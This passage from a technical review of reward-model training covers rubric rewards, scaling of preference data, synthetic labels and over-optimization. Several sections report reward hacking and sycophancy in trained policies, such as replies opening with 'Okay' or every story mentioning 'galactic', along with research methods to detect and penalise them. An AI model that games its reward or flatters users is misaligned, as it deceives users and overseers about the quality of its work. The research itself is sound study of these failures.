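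The correction works with other augmentation methods only under two conditions. First, the judge must not have learned from the human labels used to correct it. A self-trained teacher may reproduce those labels almost perfectly, which leaves almost nothing to correct in the sample even if the teacher errs elsewhere. In the experiments, self-training gained only 0.05 from the correction. Second, people must label a random sample, whereas *RLTHF* sends them the doubtful pairs. A developer can account for this by replacing n/m with one divided by each pair's chance of selection, but this can't correct pairs that had no chance of selection.

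### Limiting the reward model to a rubric

A developer can also restrict what a reward model is able to learn. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built one from a rubric, a list of separately scored behaviours. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

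reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The preference labels determine only the weights on the items. If the labels reward an unwanted behaviour that has its own item, the developer can see that item's weight and change it. If no item measures the behaviour, the reward model can learn to reward it only through other items that correlate with it.

One of their tests concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user presents a poem or a mathematical solution, says that they like or dislike it, and asks for a rating from one to five. The test measures the difference between the average ratings in the two cases. Praise alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since the poem may be good, so the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response, and checks whether the judgment changes.

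The researchers fitted the weights to rankings that each of three models made while following the constitution. The rankings from Gemma 3 12B gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Nobody could have found this incentive for sycophancy by inspecting the parameters of an ordinary reward model.

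Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy by increasing amounts, along with the opposite fault of disagreeing with users for show. They used each modified reward to choose the best of several prepared responses and trained the models on the chosen ones. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the rating gap in all three models, including on written arguments, which the training data didn't contain. At the strongest penalties the gap was smaller than in the existing models they tested for comparison, but it didn't disappear. They attribute part of the remaining gap to grading errors, because a sycophantic response mistakenly given a low sycophancy score can still be chosen for training.

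In another test, the researchers altered the labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. The rubric can't express this bias, because it has an item for treating men and women differently but none for which jobs should go to whom. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped as the researchers altered more labels, while those trained with the rubric changed little. However, the comparison favoured the rubric, because its weights came from 200 altered pairs and unaltered rankings from three other tasks, while the ordinary reward models were fine-tuned only on 400 altered pairs.

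A language model still scores every item in a rubric, so its judgement still influences the reward. If it gives longer answers higher marks for completeness, length raises the reward through that item. The rubric may also omit something that matters, and Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that training could then shift towards behaviour the rubric doesn't cover. They chose among fixed responses instead of using reinforcement learning, so no policy could learn to exploit such gaps in their experiments.

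## How reward model quality changes with the amount of data

Adding preference pairs averages out random labelling errors but not a judge's systematic ones, so the value of a larger dataset depends on where its labels come from. Machine labels are cheap enough that a developer can add millions of them. On some tests accuracy stops improving as the dataset grows, but in the simplest cases each doubling of the data raises it by about the same amount, so each further gain takes twice as many new pairs as the one before.

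### Early measurements

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so the full eightfold increase raised it by a little over three points. Each doubling of the model size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

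Two years later, the Anthropic team that trained an assistant on crowdworkers' choices fitted a formula to its reward models' accuracy on helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The team didn't give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they put log(64) at about 4.2, so it must be the natural logarithm. Doubling D therefore adds 0.015 × ln 2, or 0.0104, to the predicted accuracy. For the team's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, going from 40,000 to 80,000 comparisons raises the predicted accuracy from 70.5% to 71.5%. With a base-10 logarithm, the gain would be less than half a percentage point.

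Doubling the data again, from 80,000 to 160,000 comparisons, would cost $104,000 at $1.30 per human label. If machine-labelled pairs were equally informative, the same doubling would cost $800 to $1,600 at one to two cents per pair. The formula can't hold indefinitely. If noisy test labels cap measured accuracy at about 76%, as the crowdworkers' 63% agreement rate implies, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that cap at roughly 1.2 million comparisons under the formula.

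The formula also describes only one kind of data. The trend was less regular when the team mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On the Reddit summaries, the team found that behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, which made simple predictions difficult.

Shen and colleagues, who also tested how well reward models tolerate randomly flipped labels, measured the effect of dataset size on four public datasets. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, doubling the data helped most for SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, where accuracy rose by 2.4 to 4.7 points. Larger models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones. On RewardBench, more data often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. On what appears to be its safety portion, training on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs gave better results than training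 on 140,000 pairs from the Anthropic project.

### A law for the gain in reward

Accuracy on pairs matters less to a developer than how much the policy's responses improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that this improvement follows a simple law:

gain ∝ √(min{log M, K})

The gain is the increase in true reward over the starting policy, and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. K, the divergence budget, limits how far the optimised policy's probabilities can move from the starting policy's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Best-of-N selection has a divergence of about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. If K is smaller than log M, the policy can't move far enough to benefit from a better reward model, while if log M is smaller, the reward model isn't accurate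 enough to guide a bigger move.

The law comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random share p of all responses suits any given prompt, and the policy picks one of them. Aouad and colleagues prove that:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

They derive one limit from K and another from M, and the smaller one applies.

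The limit from K rests on a standard inequality in information theory. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its response follows the original normal distribution. If the optimised policy stays within the budget, then for any positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

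The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than choose the highest, and the highest of n normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. Replacing n with 1 + 2pM gives the limit, where the extra 1 allows for a policy that falls back on an average response.

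The logarithm appears because very good responses are rare under a normal distribution. The best of 100 responses averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9.

No training method can beat this bound within the model, because the proof assumes that the policy has perfect knowledge of every compared response. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to it. If M is 300,000, a developer can compare every pair among about 775 responses, rank them all and choose the highest-ranked suitable one that the budget allows. The resulting gain has the same form as the bound, and for large budgets and datasets it falls short by a factor of at most about √2. This holds even with noisy labels if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

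The assumption of independent rewards is much less realistic, because it means that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Reward models are useful because they generalise, for example from one invented quotation to another. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how far comparisons generalise across prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real reward models follow the law.

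### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt and had the 70B model label them. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data, from two prompts (600 comparisons) to all 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). Each trained model chose among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192, and the 70B model scored its choices. For each trained model, they recorded the gain at the N that gave the best result.

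They fitted four types of curve to the results. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for four of the ten settings. With noisy labels, about a third of the labels differed from the 70B model's ranking. The last row replaces best-of-N with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, a policy that weights responses by the exponential of their scaled score.

| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
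|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest reward model, the difference in fit was never statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger models with exact labels, √log M fitted reliably better.

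The choice between the √log M and log M curves matters mainly for extrapolation. With 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset tested, the √log M curve predicts a further gain 59% as large as the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, while the log M curve predicts one 74% as large.

The fitted curves rise slowly with the amount of data, M, because they depend on √log M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55 (using the natural logarithm), or about 40%. The measured gain can rise by a different percentage because the curves also include a constant.

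The experiment supports the slow growth better than it supports the exact formula. The short form of the law implies that the gain should have levelled off at about 3,000 comparisons, but it kept rising. The predicted levelling off follows because K could not exceed 8.0, and log M passes 8.0 at that point. The full bound is consistent with the continued rise if p is below about 0.005, but nobody has measured p.

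The same 70B model also supplied the labels, scored the results and, in effect, picked the best N, so any systematic error it made would have counted as correct. A developer wouldn't know the best N in advance. The curves show how quickly a reward model learns to match the 70B model's preferences, which may differ from people's. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test.

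### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 50 times as many pairs and tested on labels from other sources. They took pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange sites and marked the answer with more net votes in each pair as chosen. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs, using each pair only once.

Stack Exchange was chosen after a 7B model was trained separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% with Stack Exchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site gave 83.3%, so a narrow source with good labels can be more useful than a broad source with poor ones.

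As Wang and colleagues added data, the loss on test pairs followed three different trends:

- **Adversarial tests**, in which the worse response contains a planted error or answers the wrong question, improved steadily for all three model sizes.
- **Objective tests**, such as maths, code and factual questions, depended on model size. The 1.5B model improved on none of the six, the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72B model improved on all six.
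- **Subjective tests**, with labels from users of a public chat site, trained annotators or GPT-4, soon stopped improving, and some got worse.

Style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the model got 82% of pairs right when the chosen answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. More data raised accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen and left accuracy on the others about the same, so the model came to rely less on length. If a test's labels favour long answers, this improvement can look like a decline. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most subjective tests, but adding data still didn't help. The adjustment made little difference on the trained annotators' labels, so style can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that the preferences of forum voters and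 test labellers also differ in ways other than style.

Even for a single model, the best amount of data depended on the test. When the 72B model picked the best of 256 responses, its choices scored highest on AlpacaEval after 600,000 training pairs, but kept improving on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, until about 10 million. Only the Arena-Hard judge is instructed to value concise answers.

Training on forum votes helped more consistently when it was followed by training on other preference data. Wang and colleagues continued training on three smaller datasets: 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from a public mixture. The table gives the 72B model's style-adjusted accuracy with and without the initial training on forum votes.

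| Test | 7,000 pairs, without / with | 100,000 pairs, without / with | 800,000 pairs, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 70.5 / 78.8 | 75.0 / 79.5 | 82.3 / 82.4 |
| Maths | 69.9 / 77.2 | 72.8 / 78.2 | 79.4 / 83.0 |
| Votes by chat users | 64.8 / 66.7 | 65.1 / 66.9 | 68.1 / 68.9 |

With the forum stage, 7,000 pairs gave higher accuracy than 100,000 pairs without it, both here and on all eight objective tests in this comparison. The two datasets differ in labeller as well as size, since people labelled HelpSteer2 and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Still, the forum votes evidently replaced a large amount of more expensive data. They helped less when the developer already had 800,000 other pairs.

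POLAR learns to recognise responses from the same policy before it is trained on any preference labels, and its validation loss also falls predictably with scale. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits power laws to this loss, with an R² of 0.989 for model size and 0.991 for training compute. Neither fit isolates the effect of the amount of data, because compute depends on both model size and the amount of data processed. A lower validation loss also doesn't establish that POLAR's scores agree better with people's preferences.

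### More pairs with and without curation

Unlike Stack Exchange votes, which come from one consistent source, public preference datasets mix labels from many people, models and rules, and simply combining them may not improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested this on an early collection of 16 million pairs. Training on 12 million additional pairs with their original labels produced a reward model no better than the initial one. When the pairs first went through a curation process in which people guide the machine labels, scores rose as more data was added. The biggest improvement came in the automatic second stage of curation, which contributed the most pairs.

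Curated data also worked in small amounts. After training on only 1.8% of the curated mixture, about 290,000 pairs, an 8B model had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. A team that collected only 290,000 pairs might not get the same result, because this score comes from an early point in a long training run and the pairs had been curated using human labels and filters built for the whole collection.

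The finished models were all trained on the same 26 million pairs, but their scores still depended heavily on the underlying language model. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 for the 0.6B version of Qwen3 to 79.3 for the 8B version, while the 8B version of Llama 3.1 reached 85.8. Switching from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 at 8B therefore added 6.5 points, nearly as much as the 8.4 points gained by making Qwen3 thirteen times larger.

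The curated mixture also did well on a test where training on forum votes had barely raised accuracy. The Llama version matched 77.3% of choices by users of a public chat site, while the 72B forum-trained model matched 68.9% after further training on 800,000 pairs. Accuracy on subjective choices can evidently still improve, but it needs more suitable labels. Skywork's sources may also have resembled the test more closely.

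### What a fixed budget buys

None of these experiments accounts for the difference in price between human and machine labels. Banerjee and colleagues did, by giving each kind of data the same budget. A human pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness pair costs 1.02 cents, so $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Synthetic summary pairs cost 1.94 cents each.

Judging accounts for almost all of the cost of the synthetic data. Writing the helpfulness conversations and responses cost $16, while collecting 32 votes on each pair cost $1,053. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time, so a developer who accepts a different label on 8% of pairs could collect one vote instead of 32 and cut the price to about 0.05 cents per pair.

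The researchers trained policies directly on the preference data, without a reward model. They first trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to imitate the chosen responses, then applied direct preference optimization. A judge model compared the trained models' responses with reference responses. The findings describe how soon policies stop benefiting from more pairs, but a reward model trained on the same pairs could stop improving earlier or later.

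Most of the benefit of synthetic helpfulness data came from the first few hundred dollars spent on it. Beyond that, two of the policies stopped improving. The win rate of the third, Olmo 3, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the data became repetitive, because one 8B model had written all the responses and one judge had labelled them.

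Improving the policies took far more money with human data than with synthetic data. With NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons, the policies stayed close to their starting level at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, two of the three did better than they had with synthetic data at any budget. With human summary data, no policy matched its synthetic-data results, even at $13,000.

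Price alone doesn't explain the summarization result. Most of the synthetic gain came with the first $100, or about 5,000 pairs, so 10,000 human-labelled pairs did worse than roughly half as many synthetic ones. One likely reason is that the human comparisons were older. They came from Stiennon and colleagues' project, so the policies trained on them learned to imitate summaries from 2020 or earlier, whereas a much newer model wrote the synthetic summaries. Qwen2.5's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 of the older pairs and reached only 53% after 12,000. Because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, the experiment can't establish whether machine labels are better than human labels for the same responses.

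The source of the human labels mattered as well. Pairs ranked by Reddit scores left all three policies below their starting level, and removing duplicates, pairs with small score differences and unsuitable topics didn't fix this. Reddit was also a poor source in the *WorldPM* comparison.

Mixing human and synthetic pairs rarely helped. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs, because even a 90% share would have left about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% for every mixture, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone at its best budget. Conflicting styles might explain the drop, since the policies trained on mixtures wrote much shorter summaries than those trained on either source alone. A shortage of human pairs can't explain it, because every mixture contained at least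 95% as many as the all-human dataset.

These mixtures combined unselected pairs in proportions set by price. Reward models did benefit from added synthetic pairs in the West-of-N and RMBoost experiments, where the researchers chose or wrote each pair so that its two responses contrasted clearly. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small amount of targeted human data might also improve reward models more than a mixture with proportions set by budget.

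### Recording the strength of a preference

A developer can also get more information from each pair by using the strength of the preference, which the usual loss ignores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this to train reward models on fewer pairs. It ranks the comparisons in a small group by preference strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger margins. The ranking can be based on how many annotators agreed, how strongly they said they felt or how quickly they answered.

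For a group of two, let s₁ be the margin on the stronger preference and s₂ the margin on the weaker one. The training loss is the negative logarithm of:

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero. This comparison comes last in the order, which pushes the real margins above zero. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, P is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the margins are swapped, P falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53. The pairwise logistic loss would total 0.44 in both cases, because the reward model ranks both pairs correctly. With only one comparison in the group, the new loss is identical to the pairwise logistic loss.

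Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged every pair. Sorting by agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by three points, averaged over 30 training runs. It also matched the standard method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' own ratings of preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times didn't help. Response times had worked in simulations, where the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data. But the MultiPref annotators also had to fill in ratings and reasons, which probably obscured how long they had taken to choose.

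Measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so needing 30% fewer pairs doesn't save money if the developer would otherwise have paid for one label each. Using agreement is more attractive when the extra labels already exist. For example, a judge may vote 32 times on every pair, but most pipelines keep only the winner and discard the vote count. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test machine votes, and a judge can vote consistently for a response that people only slightly prefer, or don't prefer at all.

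### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the training labels and the test labels have the same source. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, and its errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. With more data, the reward model's agreement with the judge rises from 75% to 95%. If its remaining mistakes are unrelated to the judge's errors, its agreement with people rises from

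0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675

to

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815

A test labelled by the judge would show a gain of 20 points, while a test labelled by people would show a gain of 14. A reward model that imitated the judge perfectly would agree with people only 85% of the time. Agreement with people could even fall late in training if the reward model first learns the preferences that the judge shares with people and then learns the judge's peculiarities.

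Stiennon et al. and Aouad et al. tested their reward models on labels from the same source as the training labels, and both found steady gains from more data. The models trained on forum votes and on Skywork's uncurated pairs were tested on labels from other sources, so more data helped only if the two sources agreed on what makes a response better. Sources are more likely to agree about a planted error than about taste, which fits the different trends in *WorldPM*. Curation helped Skywork because it changed the labels as well as their number.

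Some new pairs also help more than others. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so each step brought new subjects. Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic pairs had new prompts too, but the same small model wrote them all, and the policies stopped improving within the first few hundred dollars of spending. A developer with a machine labeller may therefore do better to spend money on more varied prompts and response writers than on another million pairs from the same pipeline.

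A small trial can show whether more data is likely to help. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the whole set than on a 10% to 25% sample. The trial is most informative if the test pairs come from the reward model's intended use and have human labels.

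## Whether more accurate reward models train better policies

Most test pairs compare responses from language models other than the policy being trained, while reinforcement learning keeps shifting that policy towards responses the reward model scores highly. An error that hardly affects accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can therefore come to dominate training.

Suppose a reward model ranks explanations of the Moon's phases well but adds 1 to the score of any response that praises the question. If 1% of test responses contain such praise, the bonus can affect only about 2% of the pairs, so it lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, equal to a weight w times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies each response's original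 probability by exp(score/w), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With w = 0.2, the bonus multiplies the odds of praise by exp(5), or about 148. If the starting policy praises the question in 1% of responses, and praise is unrelated to anything else the model rewards, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 148 to 99, so about 60% of responses now contain praise. With w = 0.1, more than 99% do. Training moves the policy toward this optimum but usually stops before reaching it.

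### West-of-N after reinforcement learning

Besides measuring accuracy, Pace and colleagues used five reward models to train policies on Reddit summaries. One reward model learned from half of the human pairs and another from all of them. The other three learned from half of the human pairs plus synthetic pairs, which were generated with a PaLM 2 judge for one model, contrasting prompts as in RLCD for another, and West-of-N for the third. The win rates below are against a single response from the starting policy.

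| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on human labels | Best-of-64 win rate, rater model | Policy win rate, rater model | Policy win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| Half, plus judge-labelled pairs | 71.1% | 88.3% | 81.2% | 68.8% |
| Half, plus pairs from contrasting prompts | 68.8% | 86.8% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| All of the human pairs | 71.6% | 89.7% | 83.2% | 70.6% |
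| Half, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% | 85.1% | 70.9% |

No person judged these comparisons, and the rater model agreed with only 71.3% of the human labels it hadn't seen.

The West-of-N policy had the highest win rate under both judges. It led the policy based on all the human data by 1.9 points with the rater and 0.3 with GPT-4, but with about 1,000 comparisons, each win rate could be off by two or three points. Its lead over the policy based on judge-labelled data was larger, at 3.9 and 2.1 points. These results support the claim that West-of-N pairs can replace a similar number of human pairs on this task, but not that they are better.

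Best-of-64 results predicted policy quality poorly. Judge-labelled pairs and pairs from contrasting prompts both improved the reward model's best-of-64 choices, but the rater preferred the policy trained without either. Accuracy ranked the five policies in almost the same order as the rater did, partly because the rater was trained on the same human labels used to measure accuracy, so any quirks in those labels affect both measures.

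A second round of West-of-N lowered accuracy on human pairs from 72.5% to 71.5%, but raised the best-of-64 win rate from 90.4% to 91.2% when judged by the rater and from 75.0% to 80.8% when judged by GPT-4. Only the GPT-4 increase is clearly larger than chance. That increase fits the earlier explanation that the new pairs are closer to the policy's own responses than the human pairs are. The second round's results don't include a policy trained with the new reward model, so it is less certain that such a policy would also be better.

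### Over-optimization

If policy training continues for long enough, the reward model's score can keep rising while the responses get worse, an effect researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained much smaller reward models on most of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality.

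True quality rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting and optimised policies. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a describes the early gain and b how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. The best-of-N score is highest at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Beyond that, a larger N would select worse responses. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

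Random errors in the scores don't explain the fall, because errors like those in the earlier example of ranking 64 responses shrink the gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy begins to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the policy may write answers far longer than any in those pairs.

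More training data for the reward model raised true quality and reduced over-optimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through the same data gave the same result as one, while one pass through four times as much data did substantially better. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size. Aouad and colleagues later tried to provide one with a law linking the number of comparisons to the divergence budget.

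The experiment also gives some support for using held-out tests to evaluate reward models. Reward models with the same loss on unseen pairs seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or more parameters. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. Their conditions also favoured held-out tests, because the policy wrote the test responses and the same model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

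New labels during training should help. Suppose a developer divides training into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same, each stage covers a distance of d/k, and the total is:

k × (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)) = d × (a − b × ln d) + b × d × ln k

The last term is the benefit of renewing the reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. The result assumes that the new labels come from the source of true quality, but in repeated West-of-N they come from the previous reward model, whose errors may carry into the next stage.

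Over-optimization still occurs with reward models that reason before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge, the original and one given extra training. With reasoning, the policy trained with the improved judge peaked at 803 on the paper's Elo scale, then fell to 501 by step 460, below the original judge's policy at 542. Without reasoning, the improved judge's policy stayed ahead throughout and peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the original judge's policy. In a separate experiment, the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed pairs did not produce the best policy.

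### Penalties that change during training

Developers can also watch for exploits while the policy trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced a method called Dynalize that does this with two language models:

1. Every five training steps, a large model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that training is reinforcing, and adds at most one new penalty to a list.
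2. A smaller model checks every response against the list.
3. The method subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that the response triggers.
4. When none of the sampled responses triggers a penalty any longer, the method removes it from the list.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, with and without Dynalize. In one, the policy replied to people seeking mental health support, and its reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, the policy wrote short stories. Language models scored the replies from 1 to 6 and the stories from 0 to 100.

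| Task and training | Best score | Average late in training | Score at step 200 | Reward model's own score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies without penalties got higher scores from the reward model but lower scores on the benchmarks. The share of their counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly every story they wrote contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

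The model that wrote the penalties also scored the benchmarks, so the researchers had two other language models rescore the counselling conversations, and both rated Dynalize better. Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, because by far the largest improvement was in a category that marks down repetitive, formulaic replies, which many of the penalties also targeted. Dynalize still led in the other four categories. No people rated the responses, and each result appears to come from one training run.

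Baldo and colleagues also tried augmentation to solve the problem. They built about 15,000 pairs from responses written during training. In each pair, the chosen response triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. Retraining the reward model on these pairs and its original 30,000 or so examples barely changed its accuracy on test pairs, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and didn't prevent over-optimization. The policy's counselling score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits it developed were new. Pairs that correct known faults can evidently leave many others for the policy to exploit, although the study tried only one round of correction and several rounds might work.

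### What benchmarks predict

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. Scores across the tests were generally correlated, but among models that scored from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, those with higher RewardBench scores didn't consistently do better on the other tests. Because this compares benchmarks only with each other, it doesn't establish which of them predicts a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared benchmark scores with the quality of the resulting policies, and found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

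NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters by training the same policy with each. It reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, and that resistance to over-optimization mattered more. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses when trained with the smallest reward model. Response length was much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on a maths competition was about 3% higher.

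Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark *RewardBench 2* to predict practical results better. Each question has one correct response and three wrong ones, and most prompts come from real users. While building the section on facts, they found that reward models spotted planted errors more easily than errors that language models make naturally. Tests built from planted errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model will judge a policy's own mistakes.

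In a test of whether the benchmark predicted best-of-N results, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The responses came from a fairly weak model, selected because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of response made little difference.

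The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy's starting model and its training prompts.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
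| Same model family, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same model family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different model family | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but above about 50 the score hardly mattered as long as the reward model matched the policy. In the top row, the reward models' scores differed by 19 points and the resulting policies' scores by just over one, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, improved the policy little. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shares a base model with Tülu 3, so even a modest difference in starting model seems to have mattered. Malik and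 colleagues reported the best checkpoint from every run, so their results don't show any later decline from over-optimization.

Some of these failures may occur because the test prompts differ from those used to train the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured reward models' accuracy both on RewardBench 2 and on pairs for the policy's training prompts. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted the policy's improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement. The main experiment used another reward model as the measure of true quality, but using a GPT judge instead led to similar conclusions. A developer can therefore learn more from a few hundred labelled pairs on the policy's own prompts than from a high rank on a public leaderboard.

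### Skywork's tests of trained policies

The Skywork team also used its reward models to train two policies on difficult prompts. The policy scores below are averages over four tests of chat ability.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
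| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
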